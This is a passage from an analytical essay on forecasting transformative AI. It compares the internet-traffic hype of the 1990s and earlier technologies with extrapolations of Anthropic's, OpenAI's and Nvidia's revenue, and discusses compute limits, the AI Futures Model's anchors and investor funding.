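| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |

Internet traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the public first took up the web. Growth then slowed to a doubling each year, but people kept quoting the old rate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows the mistake with simple arithmetic. One popular version of the claim was that traffic doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year. At that rate from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users then had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

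Some of the confusion came from mixing up capacity and use. By 2000 UUNET's executive was saying that the network's capacity doubled every four months while its traffic doubled every year. Britain's academic network made a similar mistake on a small scale in 1998. It doubled its link to the United States and announced that demand had quickly filled the new capacity, but by its own statistics traffic rose by less than a third.

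The head of the fibre company Level 3 used the false claim to argue that the supply of fibre couldn't meet demand. Odlyzko estimated that companies worldwide spent about $200 billion on networks nobody needed. He thought the claim had contributed to this spending and had also helped inflate technology shares in general, though nobody can say how much it raised them.

Anthropic's audited revenue is much better evidence than a carrier's remark repeated in a white paper. Token counts are more like the 1990s traffic figures because they measure volume, which was a poor guide to value then too. In 2000 the American internet carried at least 13 times as much data as mobile phones but earned about half as much money. Spending on data centres is like UUNET's capacity, since both measure what suppliers expect to sell.

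Investors were wrong about the timing, but traffic kept growing quickly and the internet became as important as they had hoped. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI will eventually transform the economy, although a shortage of money for training could delay the transformation.

### How far AI resembles earlier technologies

Factory owners had to buy motors, rewire and often rebuild their factories before electricity paid off. AI reaches customers through computers and software they already have, and the developers and cloud companies pay for most of the new equipment, which is part of the reason it has spread so fast. Stanford HAI reports that nearly 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI can also do some of its own installation, such as writing the code that connects it to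 a company's records.

Many firms now add AI to their existing way of working, much as the first electrified factories used motors to drive their old line shafts. Reorganising a factory meant designing a better layout, persuading owners to scrap equipment that still worked, retraining staff and rewriting contracts, and some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s. An AI agent could draft a reorganisation in an afternoon, but that would remove only some of the delay, because managers would still have to agree to it and some of them would lose their jobs.

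The internet is a good test of whether delivery through existing computers is enough for rapid adoption. Odlyzko found in 2001 that, apart from the web and browsers, new products online still took about a decade to become widespread. Generative AI has already spread faster than that for casual use, but not yet for the deeper use that would show up in company accounts. Exponential View's team, quoted by DeLong, calls AI spending a "rounding error" even at the companies that spend most.

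Growth accounting gives a rough estimate of how much AI could already be adding to productivity growth. Generative AI revenue is around 0.2% of world output. If the price of a given level of ability falls by between 40% and two thirds a year, Crafts's method would give a contribution of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, about the same as steam's between 1830 and 1850. The range depends almost entirely on the price assumption. An effect that size would be hard to detect because national productivity growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next.

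The delays seem to be getting shorter, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computers. But three loosely dated cases can't support a forecast of ten or fifteen years for AI. Each figure depends on when the count starts, and steam's would be over 120 years if the count began with the first commercial engines in 1712.

In the historical cases, fast early revenue growth and eventual importance are only loosely related. Steam transformed Britain while spending on it grew 4–5% a year, and Zoom quadrupled its sales without changing the wider economy much. Someone with long timelines can therefore accept all the figures for Anthropic's growth and still expect decades of slow reorganisation, as happened with electricity.

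Someone with short timelines can reply that people had to work out how to use every earlier technology. Steam replaced muscle and water power, and computers replaced clerks' arithmetic, but no earlier technology could do most cognitive work, including the work of improving the technology itself. The history of these technologies is a reasonable guide to how long today's models will take to spread, but a much weaker guide to what would happen after AGI, which has no precedent.

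## Extrapolating revenue growth to the arrival of transformative AI

Some forecasters set older technologies aside and extend AI developers' own revenue trend until it reaches a level that, they think, only AGI could earn. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, put the argument this way early in 2026:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years and was about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
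2. The leading AI developer will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

Larsen took the argument seriously but doubted the growth premise, since he expected growth to slow but couldn't predict when. He was more comfortable with the revenue threshold, because revenue reflects AI's effects in the world more directly than benchmark scores or computing power do. He set the threshold's lower limit at $100 billion a year because he thought AGI in 2026 unlikely. He set the upper limit at $10 trillion a year, reasoning that one company would then take in about a tenth of current world output and the whole AI industry would probably take in at least half.

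Larsen also set a fairly low bar for AGI, defining it as the point at which losing its AI systems would slow a developer's AI research more than losing its human staff would. A system could pass that test and still do most office jobs badly, so a developer might reach AGI while its revenue was still modest.

### The formula

If revenue grows by the same factor every year, the number of years until it reaches a target is:

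T = ln(target revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

From $10 billion at tenfold growth, $100 billion is ln(10) ÷ ln(10) = 1 year away and $10 trillion is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(10) = 3 years away. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026. Starting from there, the formula gives these dates:

| Yearly growth | Anthropic reaches $1 trillion | Anthropic reaches $10 trillion |
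|---|---|---|
| 10× | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 4.6× (pace of the third quarter of 2026) | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 3× | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2× | June 2030 | October 2033 |

When growth is fast, an error in the target has little effect on the forecast date. Raising the target from $10 trillion to $20 trillion adds less than four months at tenfold growth. An error in the growth rate matters much more, since slowing from tenfold to threefold adds more than two years. Because Larsen assumed tenfold growth, his hundredfold range of targets gives a window only two years wide. At threefold growth, the window would be more than four years wide.

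### Slower versions of the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation in 2025 of when AI would account for about a fifth of US GDP, or $6 trillion. He estimated that AI developers would earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and that their revenue was tripling annually. He assumed that AI's effect on GDP would be ten times the developers' revenue, because customers keep most of the value. US revenue would therefore have to reach $600 billion, 60 times its 2025 level. At that growth rate, this would take 3.7 years, until early or mid-2029.

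Greenblatt gave a roughly 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least that fast and reach the target before 2030. He thought the extrapolation made very short timelines plausible but did not rule out much longer ones.

Revenue has exceeded his projection. If half of the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in October 2026, about $66 billion, triples each year, it will reach $600 billion in late 2028. His multiplier of ten looks too high, though. It implies that AI already adds about $650 billion to US GDP, and that most of this arrived within the past year, raising growth by nearly two percentage points. Economists have found only early and mixed evidence of economy-wide effects. With a multiplier of three, the target rises to $2 trillion and the date moves to late 2029.

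Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, a chip company that publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI, to the point at which AI can do all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so Erdil multiplied this by four to get $30 trillion, then cut it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

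If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown linearly, by about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought a linear projection was too pessimistic and chose a path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. Nvidia needed a little over seven doublings. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 1.43 times as long as the last, seven doublings take 26 years. His overall median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it within ten.

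Erdil's long timeline depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. If the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, seven doublings take just under ten years, and if it falls by 20%, they take 15. He was therefore wrong to claim that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter because any slowdown would lead to a wait of several decades. He defended a sharp slowdown mainly by pointing to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

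Nvidia's revenue has not followed either path exactly so far. It rose from $130 billion to $216 billion in the next financial year, almost exactly as much as the straight line implied. By early 2026 quarterly revenue was more than $80 billion, well above the line.

You and Bye make the simplest extrapolation. Six more triplings would take OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue from $105 billion in August 2026 to about $77 trillion, comparable to the $111 trillion world economy. They call the calculation very naive and don't present it as a forecast. They use it to argue that either growth will slow a great deal within six years or AI will reshape the whole economy.

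### What happens if growth fades

Growth could also fade gradually. Since growth multiplies, it is easiest to measure by its logarithm. If the logarithm of yearly growth starts at that of a tripling and halves each year, revenue grows 3× in the first year, √3 or 1.73× in the second, 1.32× in the third, and so on. When a share *k* of the growth survives from each year to the next, revenue levels off at:

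final revenue = current revenue × *g* to the power 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

Here *g* is the first year's growth factor. With *k* at one half, the power is 2 and revenue ends up nine times as high. With *k* at four fifths, the power is 5 and revenue ends up 243 times as high. In billions of dollars, starting from $105 billion in August 2026:

| August | Tripling every year | Growth shrinks by a fifth each year | Growth halves each year |
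|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| 2028 | 945 | 759 | 546 |
| 2029 | 2,835 | 1,530 | 718 |
| 2031 | 25,500 | 4,220 | 882 |
| Final level | None | 25,500 | 945 |

All three paths are identical in the first year, and after two years revenue on the fastest is less than twice revenue on the slowest. The long-run outcomes differ far more. On the slowest path the AI industry becomes about as large as a few of today's biggest companies, and on the middle one the two developers' combined sales eventually equal nearly a quarter of current world output. Combined revenue eventually reaches $10 trillion only if growth slows by less than about 24% a year, and one or two years of data are not enough to measure the rate of slowing.

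*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) argues that long timelines now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that people who expect this bear the burden of proof. Fast-growing companies normally do slow dramatically, which favours the sceptics. In a reply to Schubert, Josh You quoted a rule of thumb that software companies' growth rates fall by a third to a half every time their revenue doubles. Anthropic's revenue grew about 800% in 2025, then doubled more than three times in ten months. Under that rule, its growth would have fallen to between 90% and 220% a year. It has slowed less than that, to an annualised rate of about 360% in the third quarter, its slowest of 2026.

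Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that a straight line on a logarithmic chart is a poor starting assumption for exactly this reason. He also pointed out that the answer depends on whose revenue a forecaster extends. The table shows how much, with the same $10 trillion target for every series:

| Revenue series | Recent annual pace | Growth factor | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
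| Anthropic | $81 billion | 10, its trend since 2023 | December 2028 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $131 billion | 3, as in the six triplings | October 2030 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 3.2, its trend from 2023 to 2025 | May 2031 |
| Nvidia | $320 billion | 1.7, its latest financial year | Early 2033 |

Anthropic's trend line is the least suitable of the four for extrapolation, although Larsen used it. Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which it can do only once. If both companies had stayed on their trends, Anthropic would have earned about $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and OpenAI less than $1 trillion. OpenAI could then have made more money by renting its computers to Anthropic than by running its own models.

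Lifland added that base rates can't settle the question either, since no company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so applying them strictly would imply that AGI never arrives. A more useful way to apply them is to ask how long AI developers keep growing past the point where other companies slowed.

### Narrow AI or a bubble

In a comment on Schubert's article, Yarrow Bouchard argued that the revenue could be explained equally well by an investment bubble or by narrow AI that is useful in a few fields and won't lead to AGI soon. Bouchard compared extending the trend to watching a car accelerate and concluding that it will eventually pass the speed of light, which nobody believes because people understand what limits a car.

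The bubble explanation fits spending on data centres better than it fits developers' sales. Schubert makes this point, arguing that hype is a more plausible explanation for valuations than for purchases by people who use the product every day. Anthropic's accounts support this, since its customers pay comfortably more than it costs to serve them.

Narrow AI is a much stronger rival explanation. Coding agents set off the surge that began around the end of 2025, and a product that writes software very well could earn a great deal without being able to do most other jobs. In that case, growth should slow once most programmers use such tools, unless the models become similarly useful elsewhere. Total revenue doesn't show whether coding is the only huge market for AI or the first of many.

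Bouchard's demand for a cause is reasonable, but AI revenue growth has one. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which is used to build better models. Forecasters can ask whether each step will continue, and the supply of computing power is the easiest for outsiders to check.

### The limit from computing capacity

Revenue can't outgrow computing capacity for long unless each unit of computing earns more. The growth factors multiply:

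growth in revenue = growth in computing capacity × growth in the share that serves customers × growth in revenue per unit of that capacity

*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, applies this to Anthropic. AI developers' computing capacity roughly triples each year, so tenfold revenue growth also requires about 3.3 times as much revenue per unit of capacity. A developer could move capacity from research to serving customers, but it would then train weaker new models. It could also raise its margins. If serving costs start at 20% of revenue, tenfold revenue growth on three times the computing capacity would cut them to 6% and raise the gross margin to 94%, which the post considers implausible with rivals close behind. The remaining possibility is that computing becomes more expensive and customers pay the higher price.

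In April 2025, Erdil saw no reason to expect a large increase in revenue per chip before AI automated much of the economy. The AI industry was earning about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power based on a standard Nvidia chip. That figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT's launch, even though the models had improved greatly.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew faster than its computing capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was therefore about $6.4 million per megawatt at the start of 2026 and, if capacity grew steadily, between $17 million and $20 million by the end of October. Its ninefold revenue growth came about equally from more capacity and from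 more revenue per megawatt. Revenue per unit of computing rose less, perhaps twofold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Higher margins accounted for much of the difference. According to *Revenue per megawatt*, an investor's blog post, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, and its gross margin reached 40–50% in 2025. The margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.67. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about three and a half times in each of two successive years. A third increase of that size would mean charging customers more than 20 times what it costs to serve them.

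The limit began to affect Anthropic in the third quarter, when its revenue per dollar of computing fell. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

Erdil's observation still roughly holds for the industry as a whole. In June 2026 the generative AI market was earning about $175 billion a year and the world had perhaps 28 million H100-equivalents in operation, which is about $6,000 a year for each. Many of those chips run recommendation systems and other software that isn't sold directly as AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

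Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their capacity grows a third faster than the total, they will use about 80% within five years. Their capacity could then grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year from a level near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth.

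Growth in the world's total AI computing capacity may slow sooner. The post on Patel's site splits the yearly tripling into 1.4× from better chips, 1.2× from new factories and 1.8× from shifting production lines from phones and other devices to AI chips. AI's share of output on one of the most advanced chip processes is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, which leaves little production to shift. Without that shift, capacity would grow about 1.7× a year, and tripling revenue would require revenue per unit of capacity to grow almost 1.8× a year.

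None of this makes $10 trillion impossible. A chip that could do the work of a human software engineer might rent for $250,000 a year, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. At that rate, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could bring in $5 trillion a year, although adding that many engineers would probably lower engineers' pay. Given the limits on computing capacity, revenue can therefore stay on the trend for several more years only if AI does work worth close to a skilled person's wage.

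### Would $10 trillion require AGI?

Anthropic is likely to pass Larsen's lower limit around the end of 2026, but that would not by itself be a sign of AGI, since Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year. One defender of the argument replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have gone to other shops, while AI developers sell something new. That distinction is fair, but it shows only that $100 billion of AI revenue is more significant than $100 billion of grocery revenue.

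For the upper limit, Larsen assumed that if one company earned $10 trillion, the AI industry would earn 50–100% of current world output. At the end of October, Anthropic had 30–37% of the generative AI market. If it kept that share and earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn $27–33 trillion, about a quarter to a third of current world output.

Even so, an industry of that size would earn more than the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates all remote workers are paid. AI developers would have to replace almost every remote worker at full wages and earn trillions more from physical work or services that nobody buys today. If the leading company earned $1 trillion, the industry would earn about $3 trillion, or 15% of remote wages, which very good narrow tools might achieve. The leading company's revenue would therefore become hard to explain without AGI somewhere above $1 trillion and probably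 below $10 trillion.

That level also depends on the date. Critics of Larsen's argument suggested that AI only slightly better than today's could earn trillions after a decade of diffusion, by taking a large share of what the world already spends on engineers, lawyers and medical advice. One defender agreed and narrowed the claim, arguing that if a developer earned $10 trillion by 2029, the revenue could hardly come from slightly improved versions of current AI, because firms wouldn't have had time to build the products and reorganise whole industries around them. The same revenue in 2036 would be much weaker evidence of transformative AI. You and Bye's guess that AI would become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stopped in August 2027 fits this view.

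Critics also expected that AI would still be unable to do much skilled manual work when its revenue was already enormous. This matters for predicting transformative AI, because an economy in which people still build houses and repair pipes might change more slowly than one would expect from AI revenue. It doesn't weaken revenue as a sign of AGI, which is usually defined as covering only cognitive work.

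The threshold would also fail if AGI arrived while revenue was still below $100 billion a year. Schubert cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even assuming that AI outperforms the best people in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert suspects that the economists hadn't fully absorbed the assumption. But if their forecast is right, very capable AI could exist for years without the revenue that Larsen's argument would lead a forecaster to wait for.

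### The puppy that must become a giant

One critic thought the argument circular and compared it to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that doubles in size in a few weeks. On that trend, the puppy will soon be bigger than the fictional giant dog Clifford, and since only a mutant could grow that big, the puppy must be a mutant. The critic argued that Anthropic could likewise reach $10 trillion only by building AGI, so anyone who forecasts $10 trillion has already assumed AGI.

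Defenders replied that everyone knows puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. Another reply was that revenue measures how fast AI is improving, and that the argument is no longer circular if its conclusion avoids the word AGI. Larsen's claim then becomes that, at the current growth rate, Claude will take over a huge part of the economy within a few years. The critic accepted that wording.

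Probabilities make clear what remains of the objection. If revenue of $10 trillion by the end of 2028 is impossible without AGI, then:

P(Anthropic earns $10 trillion by the end of 2028) ≤ P(AGI by the end of 2028)

Someone who gives AGI by then a 5% chance can give the revenue trend at most a 5% chance of continuing that long. Extending the trend line can't change their mind, because the extension is a forecast they don't share. Revenue that has already arrived can change it. Someone who thought in January that Anthropic's revenue would pass $80 billion by October only if AI was on the way to AGI should now have shorter timelines, while someone who thought coding tools alone could get it there has learned much less.

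Share prices offer a rough check on how widely people believe the extrapolated part of the trend line. Anthropic's planned price range valued it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Ehsan. If the company had annual revenue of $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and investors then valued it at only one year's sales, that outcome would be worth about $6.2 trillion today, discounted at a steep 25% a year. Buyers at $1.02 trillion would be giving it at most a one-in-six chance, even if Anthropic were worthless otherwise, and a more normal multiple of sales would imply a far lower chance. Investors can be wrong, and some may doubt that shareholders would be allowed to keep so much money.

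### After the slowdown of late 2026

Larsen's growth premise still holds when growth is measured by calendar year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it needs to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026 to grow tenfold again. If it kept growing at October's pace of 14% a month, it would reach about $105 billion by then.

However, nearly all of the faster growth came in the first half. To stay on the trend through 2027, Anthropic would have to grow 21% every month. It grew a little under 14% a month in the third quarter and again in October. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, went further and concluded from estimated monthly figures that revenue had barely grown between July and September. October's jump suggests that he declared the end of rapid growth too early, though growth was still slower than in the spring.

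Anthropic's next quarterly figures may understate how fast its business is growing. If its run rate grows 14% a month through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $23.2 billion, about 37% more than in the third quarter. That rise would be smaller than the previous quarter's 47% because growth was slow in late summer.

Combined revenue has followed a similar pattern. You and Bye noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double it again. They warned against taking these uncertain dates and figures literally. Between August and the end of October, the doubling time lengthened to eight or nine months, longer than in 2024 or 2025. At that rate, revenue grows about 2.6× a year, slightly less than the tripling required by the six-step path to the size of the world economy.

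With growth of 2.6× a year and October's $131 billion, the fading-growth formula gives a final level of about $0.9 trillion if growth halves each year and $16 trillion if it shrinks by a fifth each year. The possible end points therefore depend much more on the unknown rate of fading than on the autumn slowdown. The slowdown mainly removed the case for using tenfold growth. Using the third quarter's pace instead moves Larsen's upper limit from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029, and any further slowing pushes it into the 2030s.

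Sceptics' forecasts haven't done especially well either. In May, Bouchard cited a leaked Anthropic projection of $150 billion in revenue for 2029 as a reason to dismiss the trend. At the third quarter's pace, the run rate would pass that figure in March 2027. Bouchard also offered to bet that Anthropic would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026, which now looks likely, and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. October's pace would bring it to about $204 billion on that day, and the third quarter's pace to about $198 billion.

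Larsen's colleagues had already expected revenue growth to slow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, used yearly growth of 5–7× for the leading developer instead of the tenfold trend. In November, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier while revenue growth was slowing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI researchers that outperform the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

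## Revenue in models of AI progress

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uses revenue less directly than these extrapolations do. It feeds revenue into a model of AI research, where it helps to estimate how capable AI must become before it can replace a developer's programmers. A model can also treat revenue as a cause of progress, because revenue pays for computing power. Forecasters will react differently to a slowdown in sales depending on which way they use revenue.

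### From revenue to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model simulates how quickly AI takes over the work of improving AI. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling efficiency through better algorithms counts as much as doubling training compute.

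Nobody can observe how much effective compute the Automated Coder will need. The forecasters therefore look for an anchor, something measurable that rises with ability and whose value at the milestone they can guess. They had been wary of using revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calculated that developers' revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 on its current trend, but objected that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what revenue counts as AGI. Eight months later the group adopted it as one of three anchors, in four steps:

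1. Put ability on a scale. The forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In their model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. The index stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year.
2. Fit an exponential curve from the index to the leading developer's annualised revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters expect this to slow and assume 5–7× a year.
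3. Guess what the leading developer will earn when it has just built an Automated Coder.
4. Find the index level that matches this revenue, convert it to effective compute, and let the model simulate when developers get there.

If *g* is the growth in revenue per 15 points, then:

points still needed = 15 × ln(revenue at the milestone ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(*g*)

The third step is a guess that can't be checked against any past event. The thresholds below are invented to show how much the guess matters. The table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion in mid-August 2026 and uses sixfold growth per 15 points.

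| Revenue at the milestone | Points still needed | Date at 15 points a year | Date at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 13 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| $1 trillion | 23 | February 2028 | May 2027 |
| $3 trillion | 32 | October 2028 | September 2027 |

At the current pace, a tenfold difference in the threshold moves the date by about 15 months. The last column shows the advantage of tying revenue to ability instead of to the calendar: the date moves earlier if AI starts to speed up its own development, and later if a shortage of data centres slows that development down.

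The curve attributes all revenue growth to better models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it ignores the share of computing power that serves customers and the margin on each sale, both of which raised Anthropic's revenue in 2026. If such one-off gains accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the sixfold growth, later growth would be fourfold per 15 points. Revenue would then reach $1 trillion after 30 more points instead of 23, a delay of about five months.

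Readers of the AI Futures Project's post raised the familiar doubts that adoption and financing can increase revenue without any gain in ability, and that competition can hold revenue down while ability rises. Competition is the bigger problem for this method because the method follows a single company, whose sales depend on how close its rivals are.

Coding is also only part of what developers sell. In February 2026 Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue, though other companies' coding tools also run on Claude. If sales of office assistants doubled, the leading developer would move closer to the threshold without its models writing code any better. A commenter on the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues suggested a narrower test: whether income from AI coding will soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. If 30 million engineers earned $50,000 each,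 their combined income would be $1.5 trillion, about 600 times Claude Code's run rate in February. This threshold is less arbitrary, but a developer could replace its own programmers years before the rest of the world replaced theirs.

### The dates from uplift and task length

The forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that:

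time to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× at the milestone. That requires 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model puts uplift at the milestone at 32×, which would add less than four months. The date is more sensitive to the other two inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months moves it forward to November 2027, and a current uplift of 1.2× pushes it back to May 2029.

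Both of those values have some support. METR measured an uplift of 1.04–1.2×, which it considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave 4×, up from 1.25× seven months earlier. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean, so the apparent growth is doubtful. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because he deferred to colleagues.

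One reader objected to the whole approach because a firm might still need its programmers even if they worked 20 times faster. Another commenter replied that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much of the work remains. That seems reasonable for most of the work, but the milestone depends on AI taking over the last part.

The third anchor is METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks a model can complete. It is easier to measure than uplift and more closely related to coding than revenue is. But the forecasters can't say what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

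All three methods gave similar dates. Each forecaster chose the weights, and uplift received the most. A reader who quoted the model's website reported that uplift had a weight of 49.9% and a median date of October 2027, apparently in Kokotajlo's version. That leaves about half the weight for revenue and time horizon together. Kokotajlo moved the model's combined date one month earlier, to November 2027, so the combined median must have been about December. Revenue and time horizon together must then have given a date slightly later than December.

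The forecasters' overall dates for the Automated Coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were much further apart than the three methods:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

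Some of the spread comes from adjustments outside the model. Lifland added time to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods agreed and became somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models would be, because the methods differ only in their anchor. The same people also chose all the inputs, although they tried to do so before seeing the results. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that the speed-up implied by METR's estimate had a probability of less than 4% in even the most aggressive August version.

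### Revenue as the source of computing power

In the feedback loop from revenue to better AI, a developer spends revenue on computing capacity, which allows better models, which bring in more revenue. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer keeps that ratio while its revenue doubles from $80 billion to $160 billion a year, its computing budget rises from $47 billion to $93 billion. At constant prices, the larger budget buys twice the capacity, though long-term orders take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

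The strength of the loop depends on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power rather than better software. Developers' capacity roughly triples each year, while the index rises by 15 points. The next table shows the effect of one doubling of revenue, assuming that revenue grows sixfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

| Share of progress due to computing | Points gained from doubling capacity | Extra revenue in the next round | Total growth after all rounds |
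|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.2 | 46% | 4.6× |
| Half | 4.7 | 76% | 43× |
| Two thirds | 6.3 | 113% | No limit |

Above a share of about 61%, each round is larger than the last and the loop sustains itself. In most of the AI Futures Model's simulations, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software, which would put the loop below that point. The table overstates the effect if diffusion produced some of the sixfold growth. World chip production would also eventually limit any real loop, as Epoch AI expects.

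The August model left this loop out. It takes the growth of computing power as an input, and Halstead noted that nobody had updated those inputs since December 2025, although he had since come to expect more investment. The 2026 revenue boom therefore affected the forecast as evidence of AI capability, but not as a source of funding for chips.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, and Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model have a feedback loop driven by research instead of sales. Both divide the development of software and chips into many tasks. As AI automates more of them, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate further tasks. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Computing power is an input to the research, so forecasters still have to consider where the money for it will come from.

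### Earned money and investors' money

A stall in revenue slows progress and lengthens timelines if developers have to earn their computing budgets, but matters much less if investors will pay regardless. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, tested how long investors could keep paying. The capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had received was growing 2.2× to 3.5× a year. If those trends continued, the three companies would absorb over 60% of the money in American venture capital funds by July 2027, and more than the world's total wealth by July 2033.

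Investors have kept up with 3.5× growth so far. Anthropic had received about $30 billion by September 2025, and growth at that rate would have taken the total to about $127 billion by the time it filed its prospectus. It had raised $141 billion by then. But investors also respond to revenue. AI shares fell in October 2026 on the report that OpenAI's revenue was well below earlier accounts (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, though they don't mean investors are refusing to invest.

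Anthropic's contracts are the best available test. The company has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Some agreements are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

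If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $344 billion. Over the same period, its computing commitments would cost $452 billion and its other expenses about $95 billion, at the third quarter's rate and excluding the charge for matching employees' donations. After spending its $131 billion in cash, Anthropic would be about $70 billion short, not counting what it raised by listing its shares. If revenue instead rose to about $100 billion a year and then stopped growing, Anthropic could pay these costs without new money. At October's pace of growth, revenue would reach that level in under two months.

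A revenue stall in 2027 would therefore not force Anthropic to cut its computing immediately. It could even help research for a while, because capacity under a take-or-pay contract costs the same whether or not customers use it, and a developer with falling sales could use the spare chips for training.

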